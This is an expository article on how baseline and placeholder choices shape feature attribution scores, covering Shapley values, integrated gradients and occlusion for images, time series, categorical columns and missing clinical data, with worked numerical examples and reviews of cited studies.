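| Baseline | Neither | p alone | q alone | p and q together | Shapley value of p | Shapley value of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −4 | −3 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

With the baseline (2, 3), a single interaction explains the output, whereas with (1, 1) the explanation needs four terms and q appears irrelevant. Ren and colleagues therefore define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest substantial terms. Finding it exactly would mean checking every set of features, so they instead adjust the baseline values step by step to reduce the effects that features have when few others are present. They target these effects because wrong baselines break a large interaction into many small ones.

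On artificial functions made of sums, differences and products, the learned values gave correct Shapley values for 100% of the features, compared with 82.88% for zero and 72.63% for the mean. But Ren and colleagues used the same principle of simplicity to decide which scores were correct. One of their functions includes the term 1.15(x₅ − 0.91), with x₅ = 1. They take 0.91 as the absent value, so they treat 0.10 as the correct score and the 1.15 from a zero baseline as an error. The correct score shouldn't depend on how the term is written, but if it is written as 1.15x₅ − 1.05, zero looks like the natural absent value.

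Their fairer test used a decision tree for images of digits, where the tree's structure determines the scores. The learned baseline reached 96.84%, compared with about 93% for both zero and the mean, which is a real but much smaller improvement.

The census data on income has no known correct scores, so Ren and colleagues appeal to common sense. A competing method called SAGE gave one person's capital gain of zero a large positive score for the prediction that the person earns over $50,000. Ren and colleagues call this score abnormal. It does look odd, but a model can learn odd things, and an explanation that hides them isn't more faithful. The learned values are best seen as the choice that gives the simplest account of a model, and a patient or a bank customer may need a different comparison.

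### A healthy version of the same patient

The healthy glucose baseline of 5.0 came from knowledge outside the model about what a normal reading is. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to medical images, where "normal" differs from patient to patient. They want a baseline that is neutral for the model, medically plausible and close to the patient's own image, so they use generative models to turn a scan with signs of disease into a healthy version of the same scan.

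Their clearest case against zeros is manometry, which records the pressure in the gullet as a patient swallows. In some disorders the normal waves of pressure are absent, so low values are the sign of disease. Because a baseline of zeros nearly matches these values, integrated gradients gives low scores to the region that shows the disease.

Geiger and colleagues measured the share of the total attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased:

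| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 random healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version of the same image (best variant) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The best variants reduced this false-positive attribution relative to zeros by about 15% for manometry and 8% for each of the other two. Images of other healthy people helped much less, and on brain scans they did worse than zeros. This suggests the reference has to match the patient in everything except the disease. A single healthy value per column, like our 5.0, may therefore be too crude if normal values vary with age or sex.

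These reductions partly follow from the design. The healthy version resembles the original outside the diseased region, so xᵢ − bᵢ is small there and the score must be too. But the model's gradients must also contribute something, because the difference between the two images did considerably worse as an explanation by itself, with at least 87% outside the region on all three datasets. A more basic limitation is that the marked region shows where doctors see disease, and a classifier may rely on something else. Even with the best baseline, 60 to 85% of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

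The same approach could work for tables, where generating a healthy version means changing a few columns. Geiger and colleagues mention one earlier method of this kind for medical records, but say its developers didn't compare it with other baselines.

### Time series

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes zero as the typical baseline for integrated gradients on time series. Zero has an even less stable meaning in time series than in tables, because developers often standardise each series separately, as *Explanation Space* (2024) points out. For example, standardising the readings 2, 2, 2 and 6, which have a mean of 3, gives roughly −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7. Zero then stands for 3, a value that never occurs in this series, and it stands for a different value in any series with a different mean.

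*Explanation Space* proposes two remedies. One shifts the series so that its minimum is zero, which makes the three resting readings score 0. The other attributes scores to the differences between successive readings, here 0, 0 and 4, so that every flat stretch becomes zero. The second remedy suits recordings in which nothing happens while the signal is flat, but it would suit manometry badly, because a flat signal there can be a sign of disease.

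Other explainers replace part of a series with its own mean, the mean of all series, or noise. *timeXplain* (2020) offers all three as well as zeros. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) warns that noise adds peaks and slopes, which forecasting models often rely on. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws each hidden reading from a normal distribution with the training mean and variance for that feature and time step. Each reading is plausible by itself, but the draws are independent, so a smooth signal can become jagged.

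Jang and colleagues identify a separate problem with the path from zero to the real series. Halfway along it, our four readings are 1, 1, 1 and 3. The last is still three times the others, so the method never tests how the model responds when that pattern is broken. The shrunken series may also be unlike anything in the training data. Their method, TIMING, therefore keeps random stretches of the series at their real values, scales only the rest, and combines the results over many random choices.

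To test it, they removed the 50 highest-scoring points one at a time and added up the changes in the model's predictions. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, TIMING reached 0.366 and ordinary integrated gradients with a zero baseline reached 0.342, each with an uncertainty of 0.021. The gain is small, but the zero baseline did surprisingly well. The best of three recent methods designed for time series reached only 0.204. One of the three, an early version of TimeX++, scored 0.027. TimeX++ trains a network to turn a partly hidden series into a realistic one, so a realistic replacement doesn't guarantee a good result on this test. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further.

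Doctors take measurements at irregular times, and some models of clinical records represent each measurement as a separate event with its own embedding. According to *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), attribution scores computed with a zero embedding then include credit for the existence of the observation. A glucose test with an average result can score highly because the doctor's decision to order it is itself informative.

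## How should a categorical column be occluded?

A column of colours has no zero, mean or midpoint to use as a placeholder, because red, blue and green don't lie on a scale. But a developer can always add another category to it, unlike a column of plain numbers. An explainer can replace a colour with another colour, average the output over all colours, enter a code that matches no colour, or use an extra category for "missing" or "hidden" if the model has learned one.

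### One column, three placeholders

Suppose a model predicts the probability that a shop will sell an item within a week. For an item of a given size and price, the output depends on the colour as follows:

| Colour | Integer code | Share of recorded colours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Green | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "Missing" | 3 | – | 0.55 |

The average output, weighted by frequency, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.42. The three placeholders then give these occlusion scores:

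| Placeholder | Output with the colour hidden | Score for a red item | Score for a blue item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 0 (red) | 0.2 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Average over categories | 0.42 | −0.22 | +0.18 |
| Missing category | 0.55 | −0.35 | +0.05 |

With code 0, colour is irrelevant for the red item and very important for the blue one. With the missing category, the reverse is true. The sign of the score can also change. If green had code 0, the blue item would score −0.10 instead of +0.40. Depending on the placeholder, the score compares the item with a red item, a typical item, an item whose colour nobody recorded, or a green item.

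The gap between the red and blue items' colour scores is 0.40 in every row of the table, because we subtract the same number from both outputs. The placeholder therefore doesn't affect a comparison between two items that differ only in colour, but it does affect how colour ranks against the other columns. If the blue item's size has a score of +0.10, colour ranks first with code 0 as the placeholder and second with the missing category.

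Averages over the whole dataset can hide the placeholder's effect on individual scores. Analysts often rank columns by their mean absolute score, which in this example is 0.22 with all three placeholders. The tie is exact only because red items happen to make up half the data, so a higher output for the placeholder adds as much to their absolute scores as it takes from the others.

The most common category is another popular placeholder. Here it is red, so it gives the same scores as code 0, and half of all items get a colour score of zero.

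### What a zero stands for

The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) names integer codes and one-hot vectors as the two most popular ways to encode categories. The meaning of a zero in either encoding depends on settings the developer chose before training.

scikit-learn's *OrdinalEncoder*, a standard tool for integer codes, numbers the categories from 0 to n − 1, so a zero is always a real category. Which one it is has nothing to do with the explanation: in the documentation's example, "Female" gets 0 and "Male" gets 1. Users can assign separate codes to missing values and to categories that weren't in the training data. PyTorch Forecasting's *NaNLabelEncoder* can instead reserve code 0 for missing and unknown values. A zero placeholder would then give our items the scores in the bottom row of the table rather than the top one.

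A zero inserted before the model looks up an embedding selects the embedding of category 0, whereas a zero inserted after the lookup is an all-zero vector that belongs to no category. PyTorch Tabular's *Explainability/Interpretablity* page lists zero as the default baseline for most methods, and the library's code appears to apply it after the lookup. Users can choose a sample of training rows as the baseline instead.

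scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder* can encode an unknown category as all zeros, which it decodes as "None". By default, the encoder takes its list of categories from the training data, so no training row has all zeros. If all zeros are used to represent a hidden colour, the model's response is therefore as arbitrary as it was for Badger's strings.

Developers often drop one of the one-hot columns, because the full set always adds up to 1 and this causes problems in some linear models. All zeros then stand for the dropped category, also called the reference category. These two linear models make the same predictions for all three colours:

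- Without a column for red: 0.2 + 0.4·blue + 0.5·green
- Without a column for blue: 0.6 − 0.4·red + 0.1·green

The all-zero vector gives 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, so a blue item scores 0.40 in the first and 0 in the second. This vector does appear in the training data, and the comparison is meaningful if the analyst knows which category has no column. But if the encoder also ignores unknown categories, it encodes a purple item as all zeros too, and the first model treats it as red.

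### Averaging outputs and averaging inputs

We got the average of 0.42 by running the model on each colour and averaging the outputs. Hiding one column this way takes one run per category and involves no randomness. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses a sampled version for tables, drawing replacements from the column's own distribution and averaging the change in the prediction. The changes have to keep their signs until they have been averaged. If we average absolute changes instead, the blue item scores 0.22 rather than 0.18, because the drop from green to blue no longer offsets part of the rise from red to blue.

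Averaging the inputs instead gives the mean one-hot vector, which in our example is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an item that is 50% red, 30% blue and 20% green. A linear model still returns 0.42, but a logistic model, which adds up contributions and converts the total nonlinearly into a probability, returns 0.40. A deep network could return almost anything, since it has never processed a fractional colour. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) advises against using the mean of a one-hot vector for this reason.

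Integrated gradients has the same difficulty even when its baseline is a real category, because the straight line from red to blue passes through mixtures of the two. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* instead proposes a path that starts with the column's whole distribution and gradually concentrates the probability on the observed value, so each draw along the way is a value from the data.

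Computing Shapley values requires the model's output with many different combinations of columns hidden. Explainers usually fill the hidden columns with values from a sample of rows, so the scores vary with the sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each of a transformer's predictions five times, drawing 100 random rows each time. The most important feature differed across the five runs for 67.7% of applicants in a large credit dataset and 8.1% in the much smaller German Credit dataset. Filling a hidden categorical column with a fixed placeholder instead of sampled categories avoids this variation.

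Replacing a hidden value with a valid category can still produce an implausible row. If the explainer hides "city" in a row where the country is Japan, a random draw may fill in Paris.

### Impossible rows

One-hot encoding turns one column into several, and many explanation tools treat each of them as a separate feature. By default, Captum replaces every number in the input independently. If a red item is coded (1, 0, 0), replacing the first number with zero gives (0, 0, 0), an item with no colour. Replacing the second number, which stands for blue, with zero changes nothing, so that feature scores 0 even though the item's predicted chance of selling would be higher if it were blue.

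Sampled rows cause the opposite problem. Suppose the original item is red, coded (1, 0, 0), and the replacement values come from a blue item, coded (0, 1, 0). Hiding only the second number gives (1, 1, 0), an item that is both red and blue. Three one-hot columns have eight possible combinations of 0 and 1, and only three of these are colours. The model's outputs for the other five are used to compute the scores, even though no real item could have those combinations.

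To avoid such rows, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* treats the encoding as part of the model. If T is the encoding step and g the trained model, the explainer works with

f(x) = g(T(x))

and replaces the original value in x, for example "red" with "blue". T then produces a valid one-hot vector every time. This also gives one score per column, which is what most readers want.

Captum users can get a similar result with a feature mask, which groups the one-hot columns so that they are hidden together. The user also has to supply a real category as the baseline, because the default zeros still produce an item with no colour. Captum assigns the whole group's score to every column in it, so adding up the columns overstates the effect. With red as the baseline, each of the three columns of a blue item gets +0.40, and their sum is 1.20 instead of the correct 0.40.

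### Can the scores of one-hot columns be added up?

When an explainer has already scored the columns separately, the obvious fix is to add the scores. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) does this to measure the total effect of race on a prediction. It gives the example of a non-smoker whose low predicted risk of lung cancer has two apparent causes, "smoker = no" being 1 and "smoker = yes" being 0. An explanation may give high scores to both columns or to only one, so the split between them tells us little.

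In a linear model the sum is correct, because each column's score is a weight times a difference and the arbitrary parts cancel. This no longer holds when columns interact. Suppose a decision tree outputs 1 for large blue items and 0 for everything else, and we compare a large blue item with a small red one. Changing only the colour or only the size of the small red item leaves the output at 0, so colour and size each get a Shapley value of ½.

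Now suppose the tree uses one-hot columns. It checks that the item isn't red, then that it is blue, then that it is large. The output reaches 1 only after all three columns have changed, so each gets ⅓. The two colour columns add up to ⅔, and size falls to ⅓. If we remove the first check, which is redundant for real items, colour and size are back at ½ each. The two trees give the same output for every possible item and differ only on impossible rows. Integrated gradients produces the same thirds for a network that multiplies the three conditions.

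Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, say it is wrong to sum the Shapley values of a categorical column's one-hot columns. They prove that treating the one-hot columns as a single player, which always joins a coalition as a whole, recovers the original column's Shapley value. In a simulated example, the sign of a category's summed score depended on the encoding. In a random forest with four categorical columns from US census data, summing changed the ranking of the columns for 10% of 5,000 people. For one person, summing made education appear important when the correct calculation showed it was unimportant.

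*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) likewise calls summing the scores of the one-hot parts a common misconception. It recommends the Owen value, which divides the credit among the original columns, then divides each column's share among its one-hot parts, so the parts add up to the column's share. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) gives the same single-player result as Amoukou and colleagues.

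The sum of the separate scores gave the right order for 90% of the people in the census test, so it is a usable approximation when only those scores are available. If the model is still available, hiding the whole column is the better choice because it takes fewer runs.

The analyst's choice of categories also affects the attribution scores. Hwang, Bell and colleagues kept the model fixed and found that merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. An analyst who merges two categories can no longer measure any difference between them, so a company could hide discrimination this way without changing its model.

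### BASED-XAI

Hameed and colleagues examined how these choices affect ablation studies, which test attribution scores by hiding features, starting with those scored as most important, and plotting the model's performance as more are hidden. If the scores are good, performance should fall steeply at first and then level off. The researchers ran 1,350 such experiments on small neural networks, using three attribution methods, one synthetic dataset and four public ones.

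They made two changes for categorical columns. Each column gets one rank, based on the sum of its one-hot scores, and the tester may replace a category only with another valid one. A rule that replaces numbers with their median replaces categories with the most common one. A rule that draws random values draws categories in proportion to their frequency. A rule that uses the most distant value picks any other category at random, because no category is further away than another.

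In the example Hameed and colleagues show, the ablation curves became smoother and a reference line moved to the right. To draw that line, they add four columns of random noise to the data before training and mark how high the best of them ranks. Features to the right of the line score no better than noise, so only the part of the curve to its left is informative. One-hot encoding moves the line left because it adds many columns that hardly matter, and noise easily outranks most of them. In German Credit, for example, the 13 categorical columns become 54 one-hot columns, 41 of which are zero in any given row.

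This evidence is modest because it comes from a single example without a measured effect. The example also combines both changes, so we can't tell whether the ranking or the valid replacements made the curve smoother. A smooth curve also doesn't prove that the scores are right. The main argument for valid categories is that they avoid impossible rows. The objections of Amoukou and colleagues to summing also apply here.

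Hameed and colleagues compared baselines by how far the ablation curve fell below the curve for features in random order, measured as an area, where a larger area means better scores. When they ranked the features separately for each row, the area was 0.195 with a sample of training rows as the baseline, but only 0.081 with the median or most common category. The blind spot probably explains part of this gap, since many rows already contain the most common category. But the figures also cover numerical columns, and two of the five datasets have no categorical ones. When they ranked features by their average importance over all rows, the gap almost vanished (0.111 against 0.109), much as the choice of placeholder made no difference to the averages in the colour example.

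### Learned embeddings for "missing" and "masked"

Using a placeholder that was included in training avoids both invented colours and arbitrary real ones. *TabTransformer* (Huang, Khetan and colleagues, 2020) describes a transformer for tables that can include one. A categorical column with d categories gets d + 1 embeddings, and the extra one represents a missing value. Part of each embedding is an identifier shared by all categories in the column, so "colour missing" and "size missing" have different vectors. Numerical columns bypass the transformer and have no such embedding.

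The extra embedding's meaning depends on how the developer trains the model. If enough training rows contain blanks, it comes to mean "nobody recorded a colour", along with whatever else those items have in common. If none do, it stays untrained. Huang and colleagues deleted values from test rows to see how well the model performed without them, but their datasets had too few blanks to train the missing embedding, so they used the average of the column's other embeddings instead. This average gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, so if the output followed the embedding, our hidden colour would produce (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.50 rather than 0.42.

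TabTransformer also has an optional first stage of training on rows without known outcomes. This stage marks a random 30% of the features as missing and trains the model to predict their original values from the other columns. The embedding for a missing colour then represents a colour that exists but has to be inferred, which is closer to what an explainer needs. But Huang and colleagues describe no masking in the second stage, when the model learns to predict the outcome. Unless the rows in that stage have missing colours, the layers that make the prediction are never trained on a hidden colour.

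Sarafian and Aperstein (2025), in *Improving Deep Tabular Learning*, hide features while training their model, RuleNet, on the prediction task itself. With a fixed probability, they replace a feature's embedding with a learned MASKED embedding. They do this for both categorical and numerical columns, and in their formula each column has its own MASKED vector.

For numbers, this needs a preparatory step, because a column of incomes has no spare value for "hidden". RuleNet divides each numerical column at its quantiles, learns an embedding for each dividing point, and mixes the two nearest ones. If the dividing points are 20,000 and 30,000, an income of 27,000 becomes

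0.3 · (embedding of 20,000) + 0.7 · (embedding of 30,000)

When a model represents incomes as vectors, the MASKED embedding can be a separate vector that doesn't correspond to any income. This solves the problem with using zero, but only for models built this way from the start.

If the colour is hidden at random during training, the best possible prediction for a MASKED item is the average outcome for items that match it in all other columns. If colour is unrelated to those columns, a well-trained model outputs about 0.42 and the scores match the middle row of the table. But suppose that the size and price of this item make it 90% likely to be blue and 10% likely to be red. The output is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the blue item scores only +0.04. The model may rely heavily on colour, but hiding it changes little because the other columns predict it well. Averaging over the column's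 overall frequencies is therefore better for measuring how the model uses the colour column, and the mask is better for measuring what colour adds to the other information.

Sarafian and Aperstein introduced masking to make predictions more accurate, not to explain them. Removing both masking and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, raised the error on California house prices from 0.433 to 0.456. The best settings hid only about 3% to 13% of the features. If 9% are hidden in a table with eight columns, more than a third of the training rows have exactly one hidden column, so the model is well trained for ordinary occlusion, which hides one column at a time. Only about one row in 300 has half or more of its columns hidden. Shapley values need outputs for many such rows, where the MASKED embedding is again close to an untrained code.

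## What does the score mean when a value was missing to begin with?

RuleNet's MASKED embedding represents a value that exists but has been hidden. Many tables also have fields that were empty from the start, and an explainer has to score those too. For example, one input to a model that predicts a patient's risk of complications may be a blood test that the doctor never ordered. There is no test result to affect the prediction, but the doctor's decision not to order the test may have raised or lowered it.

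### Why an empty field can be informative

Doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about. According to *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, how frequently they measure a value often depends on how abnormal it is, or how abnormal they expect it to be. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of physical health) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients (class 1). Other gaps, such as a result a technician forgot to record, carry no information about the patient. Statisticians call such values "missing completely at random".

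A developer can give the model this information through an indicator column, which contains 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. In *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, indicator columns raised the AUC of all three models, from 0.754 to 0.841, from 0.740 to 0.836 and from 0.797 to 0.822. AUC is the probability that a model correctly ranks a random pair of patients, one from each group. One of the indicators that contributed was whether a patient had a result for AFP, a marker of liver cancer.

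Researchers disagree about whether clinical models should use this information. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* describes two concerns: the model's prediction may only reflect a suspicion the doctor already has, and doctors may order tests differently if they know that ordering one affects the prediction. Attribution scores could show how much a model relies on doctors' decisions, but only if they separate the absence of a value from the value itself.

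### Separating the value from its absence

Suppose a model predicts risk from blood lactate. The recorded results average 2.0 mmol/L, and 60% of patients have no result. The developer fills the gaps with 2.0 and adds an indicator m:

risk = 0.20 + 0.05·lactate − 0.12·m

An untested patient has a predicted risk of 0.18, and a patient with a result of 4.0 has one of 0.40. If the explainer hides both columns together, the scores depend on the replacement:

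| Replacement | Output | Score for the untested patient | Score for the patient with 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average result (2.0, m = 0) | 0.30 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| No test (2.0, m = 1) | 0.18 | 0 | +0.22 |
| Both columns from random patients | 0.23 | −0.05 | +0.17 |

If the replacement is an average result, the untested patient's score measures only the absence of a test, and the tested patient's score measures only the value. If the replacement is "no test", the tested patient's +0.22 combines 0.10 for the high result with 0.12 for having had the test. Replacements drawn from random patients give a mixture of the two, because 60% of those patients have no result.

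Hiding a value column and its missing-value flag separately can produce an impossible row, such as one with a lactate of 4.0 and a flag for "no test". Hiding one-hot columns separately can cause the same problem.

There are three other common ways to represent an empty field:

- **An imputed number without an indicator.** The model receives 2.0 and can't distinguish the untested patient from one whose result was 2.0, so the score describes an invented value. But real results rarely equal the mean to the last decimal place, so a flexible model can learn to treat that exact number as a sign that there was no test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that some information about which tests patients had remains available to its model after imputation.
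- **A missing category.** As with the colour column, replacing a recorded value with this category measures the value and the fact of its being recorded together, while an empty field scores 0.
- **A native branch for missing values.** Some tree-based models, such as XGBoost, accept an empty field as it is (software usually writes it as NaN, "not a number"). At each split, training chooses whether rows with an empty field go left or right. An empty lactate field may therefore follow the low results at one split and the high results at another. Replacing it with a number measures the difference between those branches and the branches for that number.

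*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) describes the scores to expect when the native branch handles missing values in hospital data. Values missing at random come from both high-risk and low-risk patients, so their scores should lie in the middle of the range. If most missing glucose readings belong to patients with low glucose, the scores for "missing" may lie to one side of the middle. Such a score reflects what a missing value usually implies about a patient, which may be wrong for a given patient.

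In the SHAP literature, a "missing" feature is one that the explanation treats as unknown. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) lists "missingness", the property that features already missing get no importance, as one of the desirable properties of Shapley values. This property doesn't guarantee a score of zero for a field that was empty in the data, because the model still receives something there and the explainer usually treats it as an ordinary input.

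### When mean imputation gives exactly zero

If the developer fills an empty field with the column's mean and the explainer also uses the mean as the placeholder, hiding the field changes nothing. Every difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) in the Shapley formula is then zero for any model. This is the same blind spot of the mean baseline, but here it affects every row with a missing value.

The score may no longer be zero if the explainer averages over data rows instead and the model isn't linear. Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the background sample has two rows, −1 and 1. Their mean is 0, so the developer fills a missing value with 0 and the model outputs 0.

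- With the mean as the reference, the comparison is with f(0) = 0, and the missing value scores 0 − 0 = 0.
- With the rows as the reference, the comparison is with the average of f(−1) and f(1), which is 1, and the missing value scores 0 − 1 = −1.

The score of −1 is correct for an input of 0, but nobody recorded a 0, and neither row in the sample contains one.

*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a missing value has a Shapley value of zero in linear regression with one feature, and shows how this lowers the feature's overall importance, measured as its mean absolute Shapley value. Each missing value adds a zero to that average. If half the test rows lack a value at random, the feature's importance falls by about half, although the model relies on it as much as before.

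Vo and colleagues also argue that gaps in the training data can raise a feature's importance. The regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance, and mean imputation reduces the variance. But it generally reduces the covariance too. With one feature, the fitted slope equals the slope for the rows with a recorded value, so random gaps can change it only by chance.

### Scans that patients never had

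In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) measured how much of an explanation goes to tests a patient didn't have. The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of ageing and dementia. The 307 participants had mild cognitive impairment and complete data of six kinds ("modalities"), and 91 developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years. A transformer with one token per modality predicted who would develop it.

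Kamalov hid every combination of the four costly modalities: MRI, amyloid PET scans (which show deposits of a protein linked to Alzheimer's), markers in spinal fluid, and a genetic test. There are 15 such combinations. Five strategies supplied a substitute for whatever was absent:

- mean imputation
- multiple imputation, which draws 20 plausible sets of values given the patient's other data and averages the results
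- mean imputation with an indicator
- a learned placeholder token
- removal of the modality's token from the sequence ("dropout")

The last two used models that had met randomly hidden modalities in training. Kamalov then computed exact Shapley values for the six modalities and the share that went to absent ones:

phantom attribution = Σ |φ| over absent modalities / Σ |φ| over all modalities

The table gives this share for two references: an input with every modality set to its mean, and a sample of training participants. The AUC is for predictions made with modalities absent.

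| Strategy | AUC | Phantom attribution, mean reference | Phantom attribution, sampled rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Mean with indicator | 0.897 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Placeholder token | 0.893 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Dropout | 0.895 | 0.190 | 0.131 |

Mean imputation looks perfect in one column and second worst in the other. Kamalov calls the zero an artefact and recommends the sampled rows as the default reference. The differences in AUC were within the margin of error, so predictive accuracy is little help in choosing a strategy.

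In Kamalov's description of the method, the substitute also replaces modalities that the Shapley calculation hides. Taken literally, this would give absent modalities a score of zero under every strategy, because hiding one would replace the substitute with itself. The nonzero scores must therefore come from comparing the substitute with the two references. For the indicator strategy, the filled-in value equals the mean reference, so the 0.118 in that column can come only from the flag.

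The share grew with the number of absent modalities. With one absent, it ranged from 0.046 for the indicator to 0.104 for multiple imputation. With all four absent, it ranged from 0.280 to 0.447. Amyloid PET received the most phantom attribution under every strategy.

Kamalov had expected absent modalities to get little or no credit with the placeholder token and dropout. The paper explains the result by saying that a missing scan is informative in ADNI, where it depends on the site, the phase of the study and the participant's consent. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because the models were trained on people with complete data and the gaps for these two strategies were random, so absence couldn't have predicted dementia.

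More likely, the models infer the missing scan from the other data, as RuleNet can infer a hidden colour. Suppose a positive PET scan raises the predicted risk by 0.30 and 40% of the sample are positive, but this patient's poor results on memory tests make a positive scan 80% likely. A well-trained placeholder then adds 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 to the risk, whereas scans from random participants add 0.12 on average. The absent scan gets an occlusion score of 0.24 − 0.12 = +0.12, which comes from the memory tests. Multiple imputation makes the same inference explicitly, by filling in a positive scan in about 80% of its draws.

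These scores don't measure the value of ordering the test, though a reader could easily think they do. Kamalov had four language models write 51,200 reports for doctors from the scores, and some of the reports claimed that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small. But when Kamalov restored the real scans, the predicted probability changed by at least 0.10 in 26 to 43% of cases, depending on the strategy. Estimating what a test might change requires running the model with possible results of that test.

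Telling three open-weight language models which data were absent reduced a different error, citing an absent modality as evidence, from 2.1% to 0.1% of claims. Any set of scores should therefore come with a list of what was missing.

### Does better imputation give better scores?

Vo and colleagues tested this on four datasets by deleting between 20 and 80% of the values at random. They filled the gaps with six imputation methods and also trained XGBoost directly on the incomplete data. For each approach they measured the error of the predictions and the mean squared difference between its Shapley values and those of a model trained on the complete data. These are some of the results for California house prices with 40% of values missing:

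| Approach | Prediction error | Shapley error |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost without imputation | 0.238 | 0.345 |
| missForest (imputation with random forests) | 0.239 | 0.093 |
| Mean imputation | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| DIMV (imputation from a joint normal distribution) | 0.268 | 0.067 |

DIMV had the lowest Shapley error although its predictions were the worst of these four. An analyst who picks an imputation method by predictive accuracy may therefore get less accurate attribution scores.

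Vo and colleagues also conclude that training XGBoost directly on incomplete data can seriously distort explanations. The house-price figures are poor evidence for this, because the reference scores come from a linear regression, and XGBoost would probably give different scores even with complete data. XGBoost's Shapley error was also 0.354 with 20% of values missing and 0.346 with 80%, but an error caused by missing values should grow as more go missing.

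The classification tests are fairer because they use XGBoost as the classifier. Direct training again had the highest Shapley error. On digit images with 20% of values missing, its error was 0.038, against 0.021 for mean imputation and 0.005 for missForest. Part of the difference may come from missingness bias in how the trees treat an empty field. In the house-price data, some missing incomes had scores of about +1.6, although the values were deleted at random, so the gaps contained no information about price.

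The Shapley error measures how far the scores are from those the row would have received with complete data. For a patient with no lactate result, this means comparing the lactate score with the score for a value the model never received. A method can therefore have a large error and still correctly explain how the model reached its actual prediction. Because all the gaps were random, the experiments also can't show what happens when the absence of a value is informative.

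### Shuffling values together with gaps

In *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) present NITROGEN, a model that marks each missing value with a special code instead of imputing it, and uses an attention mask to keep it out of the computation. To score a feature, they shuffle its values across patients and measure how much the model's loss changes.

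The shuffle also moves the codes for missing values between patients, so it may remove one patient's result or give a result to a patient who had none. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that their scores therefore combine the effect of a feature's magnitude with the effect of whether it is missing.

For the spinal-fluid markers, which are missing in 70.1% of the ADNI records, the second effect could easily dominate. If the test data have the same share of gaps, a random shuffle has these results:

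- 49% of records have a gap before and after (0.701²), so nothing changes.
- 42% gain or lose a result (2 × 0.701 × 0.299).
- 9% exchange one result for another (0.299²).

More than four fifths of the records that can change therefore switch between "measured" and "not measured". Shuffling only among patients who have a result would isolate the effect of the value.

The two other cohorts in the study have no spinal-fluid data at all. Shuffling a column of identical codes changes nothing, so spinal-fluid markers score exactly zero there, however much the model relies on them when they are available. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues found four features that ranked in the top 30 in all three cohorts and for all seven models they compared: age, a genetic risk factor, and the thickness of the cortex at two places in the temporal pole. Spinal-fluid markers could not have qualified, and neither could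 years of education, which was among the top features in ADNI but is missing from one of the other cohorts.

### Features missing from whole sites

When hospitals pool their data, one may never have recorded a feature that the others did. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, study how to estimate a feature's importance across a whole population in this case. They define v(S) as the negative of the model's expected loss when only the features in S are known, so a feature is important if it makes predictions more accurate.

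Filling the missing column with its mean gives every patient at that site the same value, so the column can't account for any differences between them. More elaborate imputation didn't help in the simulations. With a linear model, the squared bias was 0.111 for mean imputation and 0.112 for MICE, which predicts each missing value from the other columns.

Their method, FUSHAP, imputes nothing. It starts with an estimate from a small site that recorded every feature, and works out how far each patient there pulls the estimate up or down. A regression then predicts this pull from the columns that a second, incomplete site did record. FUSHAP applies the regression at both sites and corrects the estimate:

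new estimate = first estimate + δ · (average predicted pull at the incomplete site − average predicted pull at the complete site)

The weight δ depends on how well the regression works. If the complete site happens to have too many patients who pull the estimate up, the bracket is negative and the correction lowers the estimate. A separate test excludes sites whose data don't fit the target population.

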